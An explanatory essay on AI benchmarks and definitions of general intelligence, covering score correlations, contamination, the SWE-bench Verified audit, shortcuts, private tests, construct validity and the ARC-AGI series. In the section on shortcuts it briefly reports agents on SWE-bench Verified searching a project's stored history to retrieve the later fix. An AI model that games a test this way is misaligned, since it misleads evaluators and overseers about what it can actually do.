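A correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks doesn't by itself show that the models have a general ability, because developers' budgets could also produce it. Rich and populous countries tend to win more Olympic medals in rowing, fencing and judo because money and population help in every sport, not because the same athletes are good at all three. Similarly, a larger training run improves many scores at once. Most developers also train on much the same text from the Internet, and they all know which benchmarks their customers will look at.

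Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It warns that including models released years apart raises such correlations, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all.

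The same analysis found a common factor that captured about half the variation, and a much weaker second component on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models that scored high on this "Claudiness" component were good at operating computers and completing multi-step tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI took this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, though the second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Even if later Claude models caught up in mathematics, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they had improved generally or Anthropic had deliberately worked on the subject.

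For some purposes, the cause of a model's broad performance doesn't matter. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance across the tasks in its environment, without assuming that a single intelligence produces it. An employer could use this definition, but would first have to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each. The average can also hide which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that a system that fails only at the hardest tasks could have the same average as one that fails only at trivial ones.

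### Ten abilities and an uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of tasks on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology, which draws on a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. They adapted ten broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

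| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
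| Long-term memory storage | recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. This unevenness is often called jaggedness, which means being very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find no harder. People have strengths and weaknesses too, but someone who can do calculus can nearly always remember yesterday's shopping list.

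Developers can work around a model's weaknesses by giving it a project's whole history each time it starts work, as a substitute for memory, or by connecting it to a search engine because it doesn't recall facts reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, since rereading everything is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of tools, comparing a test without them to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding that person to write. An employer doesn't need to decide what counts as real memory, but does need to know whether the saved history works as well as memory would, and testing the model without its tools can't show that.

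The total of 57 is also old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, still relied on the published scores. GPT-6 Astra would presumably gain points for on-the-spot reasoning, because it matched people on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning, but its total is unknown. People grade the framework's tasks by hand, so two graders could also give the same model different totals.

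### Disputes over the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. In their scheme, transcribing speech earns 4 points, as many as deduction, planning and adaptation combined. GPT-5 would score 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent, if only general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning counted.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the total score to sensing and moving, so a system without these abilities could score at most 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. The theory gives no basis for choosing between these schemes, because it describes how abilities vary together in people, not how much hearing or movement should count in a machine.

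Another criticism would apply whatever the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports fixing the ten abilities in advance, because a developer then can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. But it notes that breadth here means covering many areas, not coping with conditions unlike those in training. A developer might in principle reach 100 points by training hard for each area. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar new ones, which would expose a model that had memorised the answers but not one that could do only the kinds of task it had practised.

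### Should a strength make up for a weakness?

When researchers add up scores, a system can make up for a missing ability with a strong one. Hendrycks and colleagues see the danger, and say that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to build the penalty into the score with a generalised mean:

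M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i is the score for one ability, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which lets strengths offset weaknesses even less.

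Suppose a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another. Its ordinary average is 0.5, its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and its harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18. A system that scored 0.5 on both would get 0.5 by all three measures.

Fourati applied the formula to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, using a version in which GPT-5's total was 58. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16 per cent and its harmonic mean was practically zero. He also averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

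These figures are less reliable than they look because they are sensitive to very low scores. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Its result was 16 per cent only because Fourati replaced zeros with a millionth of full marks. Using one per cent of full marks would have given 39 per cent, and using a trillionth would have given 4. The 24 per cent partly depends on the same choice. Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

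Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, as support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on it, closer to 24 than to 58. But these scores are the proportion of puzzles solved, not an average across ten abilities, so a similar number is weak evidence.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, known as H.M., could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. A geometric mean across the ten abilities might have rated his general intelligence close to zero, even though his IQ remained above average. But he also depended on other people's care for the rest of his life and could not have held an ordinary office job. The geometric mean is therefore a poor measure of intelligence but a useful check on the virtual human claim, because lacking one ability can make someone unable to do a job.

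### What "narrow" can still mean

Language models are not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but they might still be narrow in a weaker sense if their abilities extend only as far as their training. Researchers call a task "in distribution" when it resembles what a model was trained on. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asked how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution".

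Language models might get very far even if they need specific training for each task. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle, but in that case developers would have to pay for every improvement on every task, and progress would stop when the money ran out. It notes that developers are already investing heavily in specialised training material for particular industries. This is some evidence that models' general ability isn't enough for those industries on its own, though the training may also improve models at other work.

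Whether a model's ability transfers to new tasks would matter to an insurance company that wanted it to handle claims. The model might do well on ordinary claims either way, because its training has probably covered them. But if the company introduced a policy unlike any other on the market, a model with transferable ability could work out how to apply it from the wording and a few examples, as an experienced clerk would. A model that relied on having practised similar cases might go wrong, even if its benchmark scores were just as high.

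Epoch AI suggests testing for this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and is absent from the training data. If scores on it rose with the common factor, the deep explanation would become more plausible. Outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. The developer may have bought thousands of examples of a task that seems bizarre to a person.

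## Does a rising benchmark score show that a system is becoming more general?

Outsiders can't tell from a rising score alone whether a model has become more capable or only better prepared for the test. Similarly, a school's exam results may improve because the teaching is better or because the pupils have already seen the paper. Testing the pupils or the model on different tasks would help to show which explanation is right.

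| Why the score rose | New questions of the same kind | Different work that needs the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the questions or answers in training | score drops | no better |
| The developer trained it on tasks built to resemble the test | score holds | little better |
| The questions contain clues that give away the answer | score holds if the clues recur | no better |
| Faulty marking favours models that know the expected answer | score drops if the marking is sound | no better |
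| The model's ability has become more general | score holds | better |

Real gains usually have several of these causes at once, so a tester may need both kinds of check.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. It usually happens by accident, because developers collect text from much of the Internet, where people post benchmark questions and worked answers. Developers can search for and delete exact copies, but they may miss translations and paraphrases.

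Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned about 1,200 new word problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set, and tested models on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce the public questions tended to lose more. But the leading models of the time lost little, and even models that had memorised some of the old problems could solve many of the new ones, so contamination had exaggerated an ability they did have.

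### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination does more damage when the test has other faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects, and for more than a year it was a standard test of programming ability. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. It writes its own fix and passes if the result satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an earlier version. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems.

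OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that one of the company's models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a model that solved the problem under any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. Another 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

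By these percentages, about 82 of the 500 problems were extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. A programmer who solved all the others would score about 84 per cent. The best models were already close to that score, and a much higher one would be suspicious because skill alone could not be expected to produce it.

There were already grounds for it. GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software's developers had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

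OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the most serious cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many problems were contaminated, so it is unclear how many points contamination added to the models' scores.

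Faulty tests alone would lower the scores of equally skilled models by about the same amount. But a model that has memorized the original fix can pass those tests anyway, so it will outscore an equally skilled model that has to work from the description.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Leading models' scores on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

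### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without copying any of the benchmark's questions. It can write or buy thousands of similar tasks and train the model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. This isn't necessarily cheating, since a company that wants its model to repair software has good reason to train it on repairs. But the score then becomes a worse guide to how the model will perform on tasks the company didn't train it for.

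In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt found that newer models scored higher on benchmarks of general knowledge and arithmetic than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. When they gave all the models the same additional training on relevant tasks, the newer models' advantage disappeared, so it had apparently come from better preparation for those tasks. The comparison held computing power constant, so it doesn't imply that larger training runs bring no real improvement.

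Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Some versions will do well by luck, so the highest of 27 scores will tend to overstate how good the version that earned it is.

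In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that raising benchmark scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks. If he is right, scores will tend to rise faster than anyone can work out what they mean.

### Shortcuts

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to calculate, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then noticed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. People watching the hoof unknowingly moved their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans took this as a signal to stop.

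Machine learning systems find shortcuts of this kind because training rewards right answers regardless of how the system reaches them. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that recognised horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source, and the program relied on the tag.

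Language tests contain subtler clues to the correct answers. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test that involves choosing which of two statements makes an argument work. BERT, an early language model, scored 77 per cent, three points below untrained people. But words such as "not" appeared more often in the correct statements. When Niven and Kao added reversed versions of the questions, so that these words were equally common in right and wrong answers, BERT did little better than guessing.

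BERT was far weaker than current models, but more capable systems can also find more elaborate shortcuts. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some agents working on SWE-bench Verified had searched a software project's stored history, which still contained the later fix. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this.

### Do private questions solve the problem?

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks language models, doubled the weight of private tests in its Intelligence Index to 40 per cent to make the results harder for AI developers to game. It raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 60 per cent in version 5, on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

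The change seemed to show that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run, had been scoring too high. The best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. (Kimi's developer had promised to publish the network but had not yet done so.) The Chinese news site IT之家 concluded in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that the new version had removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions.

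Its own figures don't support this very well. Kimi trailed most noticeably on two tests that aren't private. It scored 37 per cent to Claude's 68 on HLE-Diamond, which has hard academic questions, and 34 per cent to GPT-6 Astra's 63 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has research tasks. Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond as public, and the weights of five other tests already add up to the private 60 per cent, so Terminal-Bench-Science can't be private either. On one of those five, a programming test called FrontierCode 2.0, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 28 per cent to 25.7, though Claude was ahead of both.

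Version 5 also spreads scores further apart overall. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at different effort settings, which let users choose how much effort the model puts into a task, grew from 20 points to 29. Harder tests could have this effect even if nobody had trained on the old ones. Artificial Analysis changed the tests and their weights when it made more of them private, so we can't attribute the wider gap to privacy alone. A fair check would compare public and private questions of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic.

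Private tests also have weaknesses. The tester must send the questions to the developer's servers if the model runs only there. Developers can also practise for a private test if they know what kind of task it contains, and Artificial Analysis publishes a sample from one of its private tests. Outside engineers can't check the questions for faults because they aren't allowed to see them. Such faults do occur, and in November Artificial Analysis regraded every model on a private set of physics problems after its authors had made the marking more robust.

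Still, the private results are hard to reconcile with the idea that scores rise only because answers leak. On AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 85 points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected share of wins of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With an 85-point lead, Astra's work would win roughly 62 per cent of direct comparisons. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this modest improvement, but training on similar office tasks might.

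### Measuring the right thing

A test can have secret questions and perfect marking and still measure the wrong thing. A written quiz about swimming, for example, won't show who can swim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists have worried about it since the 1950s because they, like AI researchers, use scores to infer abilities that nobody can observe directly.

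Andrew Bean and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Measuring What Matters* (2025). A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, examining what the makers claimed to measure, how they chose and scored the tasks, and what they concluded from the results. About half of the benchmarks relied on vague or disputed definitions of qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness. In 27 per cent, the makers had chosen at least some tasks because they were convenient, for example by reusing an existing exam. An exam written for pupils without calculators will use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't show whether the model can handle awkward ones.

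Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. If a model solves 80 per cent of 500 problems, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin is about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead on such a benchmark could easily be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability and isolate it from others, choose representative tasks, say what they have reused and prepare for contamination. They also recommend comparing models statistically, studying the errors and explaining why the score supports the claim. These precautions are sensible, but the review mostly examines what researchers justified in their papers. A poorly justified benchmark may still predict useful work well, and finding out would require comparing its scores with performance on that work.

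Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that matching people at coding or translation shows only specialised competence under well-defined conditions, an objection similar to David Rein's about the bar exam. They present no new data for this, and they acknowledge that today's models perform plausibly in a wide range of contexts. Their objection is stronger against a conclusion drawn from one benchmark than against one drawn from many dissimilar benchmarks.

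### Why a test made for people may mislead

A teacher can infer from a few exam questions that a pupil understands a concept, because people who misunderstand it tend to get those questions wrong. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this inference may fail for a model.

They state the condition formally. Let f be one way of interpreting a concept, so that f(x) says whether x is a correct example or use of it. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of all interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

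if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who answers every question in S correctly understands the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. This can happen only if its interpretation lies outside H, meaning that it misunderstands the concept in a way no person would. A test made for people is therefore valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

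Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, produce and edit examples. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The researchers scaled the recognition figure so that 1 means random guessing. Guessing on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so 0.55 corresponds to errors on about 27 per cent of the questions. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

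Plenty of students can define a sonnet and then write a bad one, so giving a definition may not prove understanding in people either. If it doesn't, some of the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues counted would also appear in a human sample. They also tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the failure rates can't be used to predict how often GPT-6 Astra would fail. The formal condition still applies to any model, however, and a high score on a human exam doesn't show that a model meets it.

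### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He offered this as an explanation of why models had less economic effect than their high test scores suggested. As an example, he described a model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second.

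Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate more, and train on them all. He suspected that developers also choose training tasks partly to do well on particular benchmarks.

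The comparison doesn't show that long practice is useless. The student who practiced for 10,000 hours may well be the better competitor, and some of what he learned might help in other work, but experiments are needed to show how much. Sutskever also has a stake in the answer, since his company is looking for a different way to train models.

### Does training in one field improve others?

Experiments have found some transfer, but it depends on the method and the field. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a card game that involves combining four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Before either kind of training, the model's success rate under the new rule was 11.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 15 per cent, whereas training the model to imitate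 worked solutions lowered it to 3.4 per cent, presumably because the model had learned the old rule as part of the answer.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues studied whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields, a larger step than a change of rule within one game. They tested more than 20 open models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. It improved in other fields too when trained with reinforcement learning, but often lost general abilities when trained by imitation.

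In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on 92,000 problems from six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other fields, but they needed training in the same field to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' pretraining text, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and science. If they are right, some of what looks like transfer is the model getting better at using what it had already learned.

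Yang Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing each many attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of solving it at least once in 100. Training can therefore raise the score a lot by making rare successes common, without making any new problem solvable. Mingjie Liu and colleagues disputed this as a general rule in *ProRL* (2025), where much longer training enabled a model to solve some problems it had previously failed at every attempt.

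These experiments can't test Sutskever's claim that models generalise worse than people, because they used models much smaller than Astra or Claude and none measured how well people transfer the same skills. But they do contradict the more extreme view that training improves only what a developer trains for. A model with a higher mathematics score will probably be somewhat better at code and science too, especially if it was trained with reinforcement learning. There is much less reason to expect it to be better at a job whose methods hardly appear in its training text.

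## Can a test measure the ability to learn something new?

A high score on familiar tasks may only reflect good preparation, so some researchers have defined intelligence in terms of learning and tried to test it with tasks nobody could have practised. The best-known of these tests are the ARC-AGI series. Sceptics have pointed to language models' failures on them, and OpenAI has cited GPT-6 Astra's good result on the latest one.

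### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, one of the people who coined the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect across all the environments a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simple ones:

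Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

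Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs a program 10 bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Deep Blue would score very low because it could earn rewards in only one fairly complicated environment. A modest program that could learn simple patterns in whichever environments contained them would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. If one could, a short program could use it to search through the environments, stop at the first with a K of more than a billion bits, and simulate it. But then a program far shorter than a billion bits would simulate that environment, which contradicts its K. Researchers can only estimate the score, for example from a sample of environments.

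Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for defining intelligence. The weights are also poorly suited to testing the virtual human claim. Simulating an insurance office would take an enormous program, so an agent's ability to work in one would add almost nothing to its score.

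### Chollet's ratio

Legg and Hutter's formula counts an agent's rewards without asking how it became able to earn them. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought this question was essential. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. A simplified version of his formula is:

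intelligence = average over tasks of [w × GD ÷ (P + E)]

P is the relevant knowledge the system started with (its priors), and E is the relevant information it received while learning. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of the solution that the training did not supply. The weight w reflects how much the tester values skill at the task. Chollet's full version also averages over the courses of training that would bring the system to the required skill.

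Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.9. The first scores 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would rate them as equals. (These numbers are invented.)

Chollet argues that a developer with unlimited training data can give a system skill without intelligence. If the developer keeps adding examples, every new case will eventually resemble one the system has already seen. The system's skill rises, but its experience (E) grows and the generalization difficulty (GD) shrinks, so the ratio falls. Building in the answers also lowers the ratio, because it raises the system's prior knowledge (P). AlphaStar's 200 years of StarCraft practice would therefore count heavily against it, however well it played.

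A reader can accept this argument without accepting the whole definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

Chollet's ratio is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's sum, because he also measures information by the length of the shortest program. No one knows how to work out how much of a language model's training text is relevant to a given puzzle, either. His practical solution was a test that tries to put everyone on an equal footing by using puzzles that are new to every test-taker and require only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

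### Two sets of grid puzzles

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the "before" grids contain green lines on a black background. Some lines form closed loops, and others have gaps. In the "after" grids, the space inside each closed loop is yellow. Most people work out the rule quickly, and general knowledge would not help them do it.

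Early language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Specialised programs did better. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent by trying combinations of hand-written operations, and the MindsAI team reached 55.5 per cent in 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent within the cost limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles, but the jump was far larger than ARC Prize had expected.

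People don't solve every puzzle either. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 76 per cent on the practice puzzles and 64 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, often several in one puzzle. A typical puzzle takes a person five minutes, up from 30 seconds. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while language models without extended reasoning scored zero and reasoning models scored below 10 per cent. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for Poetiq's system, which added the company's own software to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq then reported 75 per cent on the public puzzles using GPT-5.2, above the human testers' average of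 60 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

ARC Prize suspects that some of this came from practice. Its technical paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the benchmark's own colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC-AGI. The model had evidently trained on such puzzles, though this doesn't show how much it gained. Developers could also have had a model invent and check millions of practice puzzles. Training on those would let a model gain skill through the volume of data, which Chollet had designed the test to prevent.

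### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. A model is told in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not how to win.

The player has to discover what the controls do, which shapes are objects, what rules they follow and what counts as winning, then plan a route to the goal. For example, a player might find that pressing a key moves a small block, notice that the block changes colour when it crosses a certain tile, and guess that the block has to match a door's colour. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers checked that random play would not beat a level more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed some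 luck in the easy opening levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level on their first try. (As printed, the formula squares the cap and would allow 132 per cent. The paper's text caps each level at 115 per cent, as does *VISTA* (2026), a later study of AI agents on the public games.)

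Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the AI takes 30. It scores (20 ÷ 30)², or 44 per cent. With 40 actions it would score 25 per cent, and with 100 it would score 4 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, so 4 per cent is the lowest possible score for a completed level. In the paper's example, an AI takes 100 actions against a person's 10 and scores 1 per cent, but under this rule it would be stopped at 50 actions.

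Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If our AI matched people on the first three levels, scored 0.44 on the fourth by taking 30 actions, and never finished the fifth, its score for the game would be 6/15 + (4/15 × 0.44), or about 52 per cent. The benchmark score is the average over all the games, not the share of games solved. A model that won every game but took twice as many actions as people would get only 25 per cent.

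### What "humans score 100 per cent" means

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the comparison "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco as testers and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they won.

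The average tester did much worse than 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent under the rules for models. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 complained that ARC Prize had chosen a metric that guaranteed high scores for humans and penalised anything slightly below them. The complaint is fair about the slogan, but it matters less for the models of early 2026, which would have scored very poorly on any scale.

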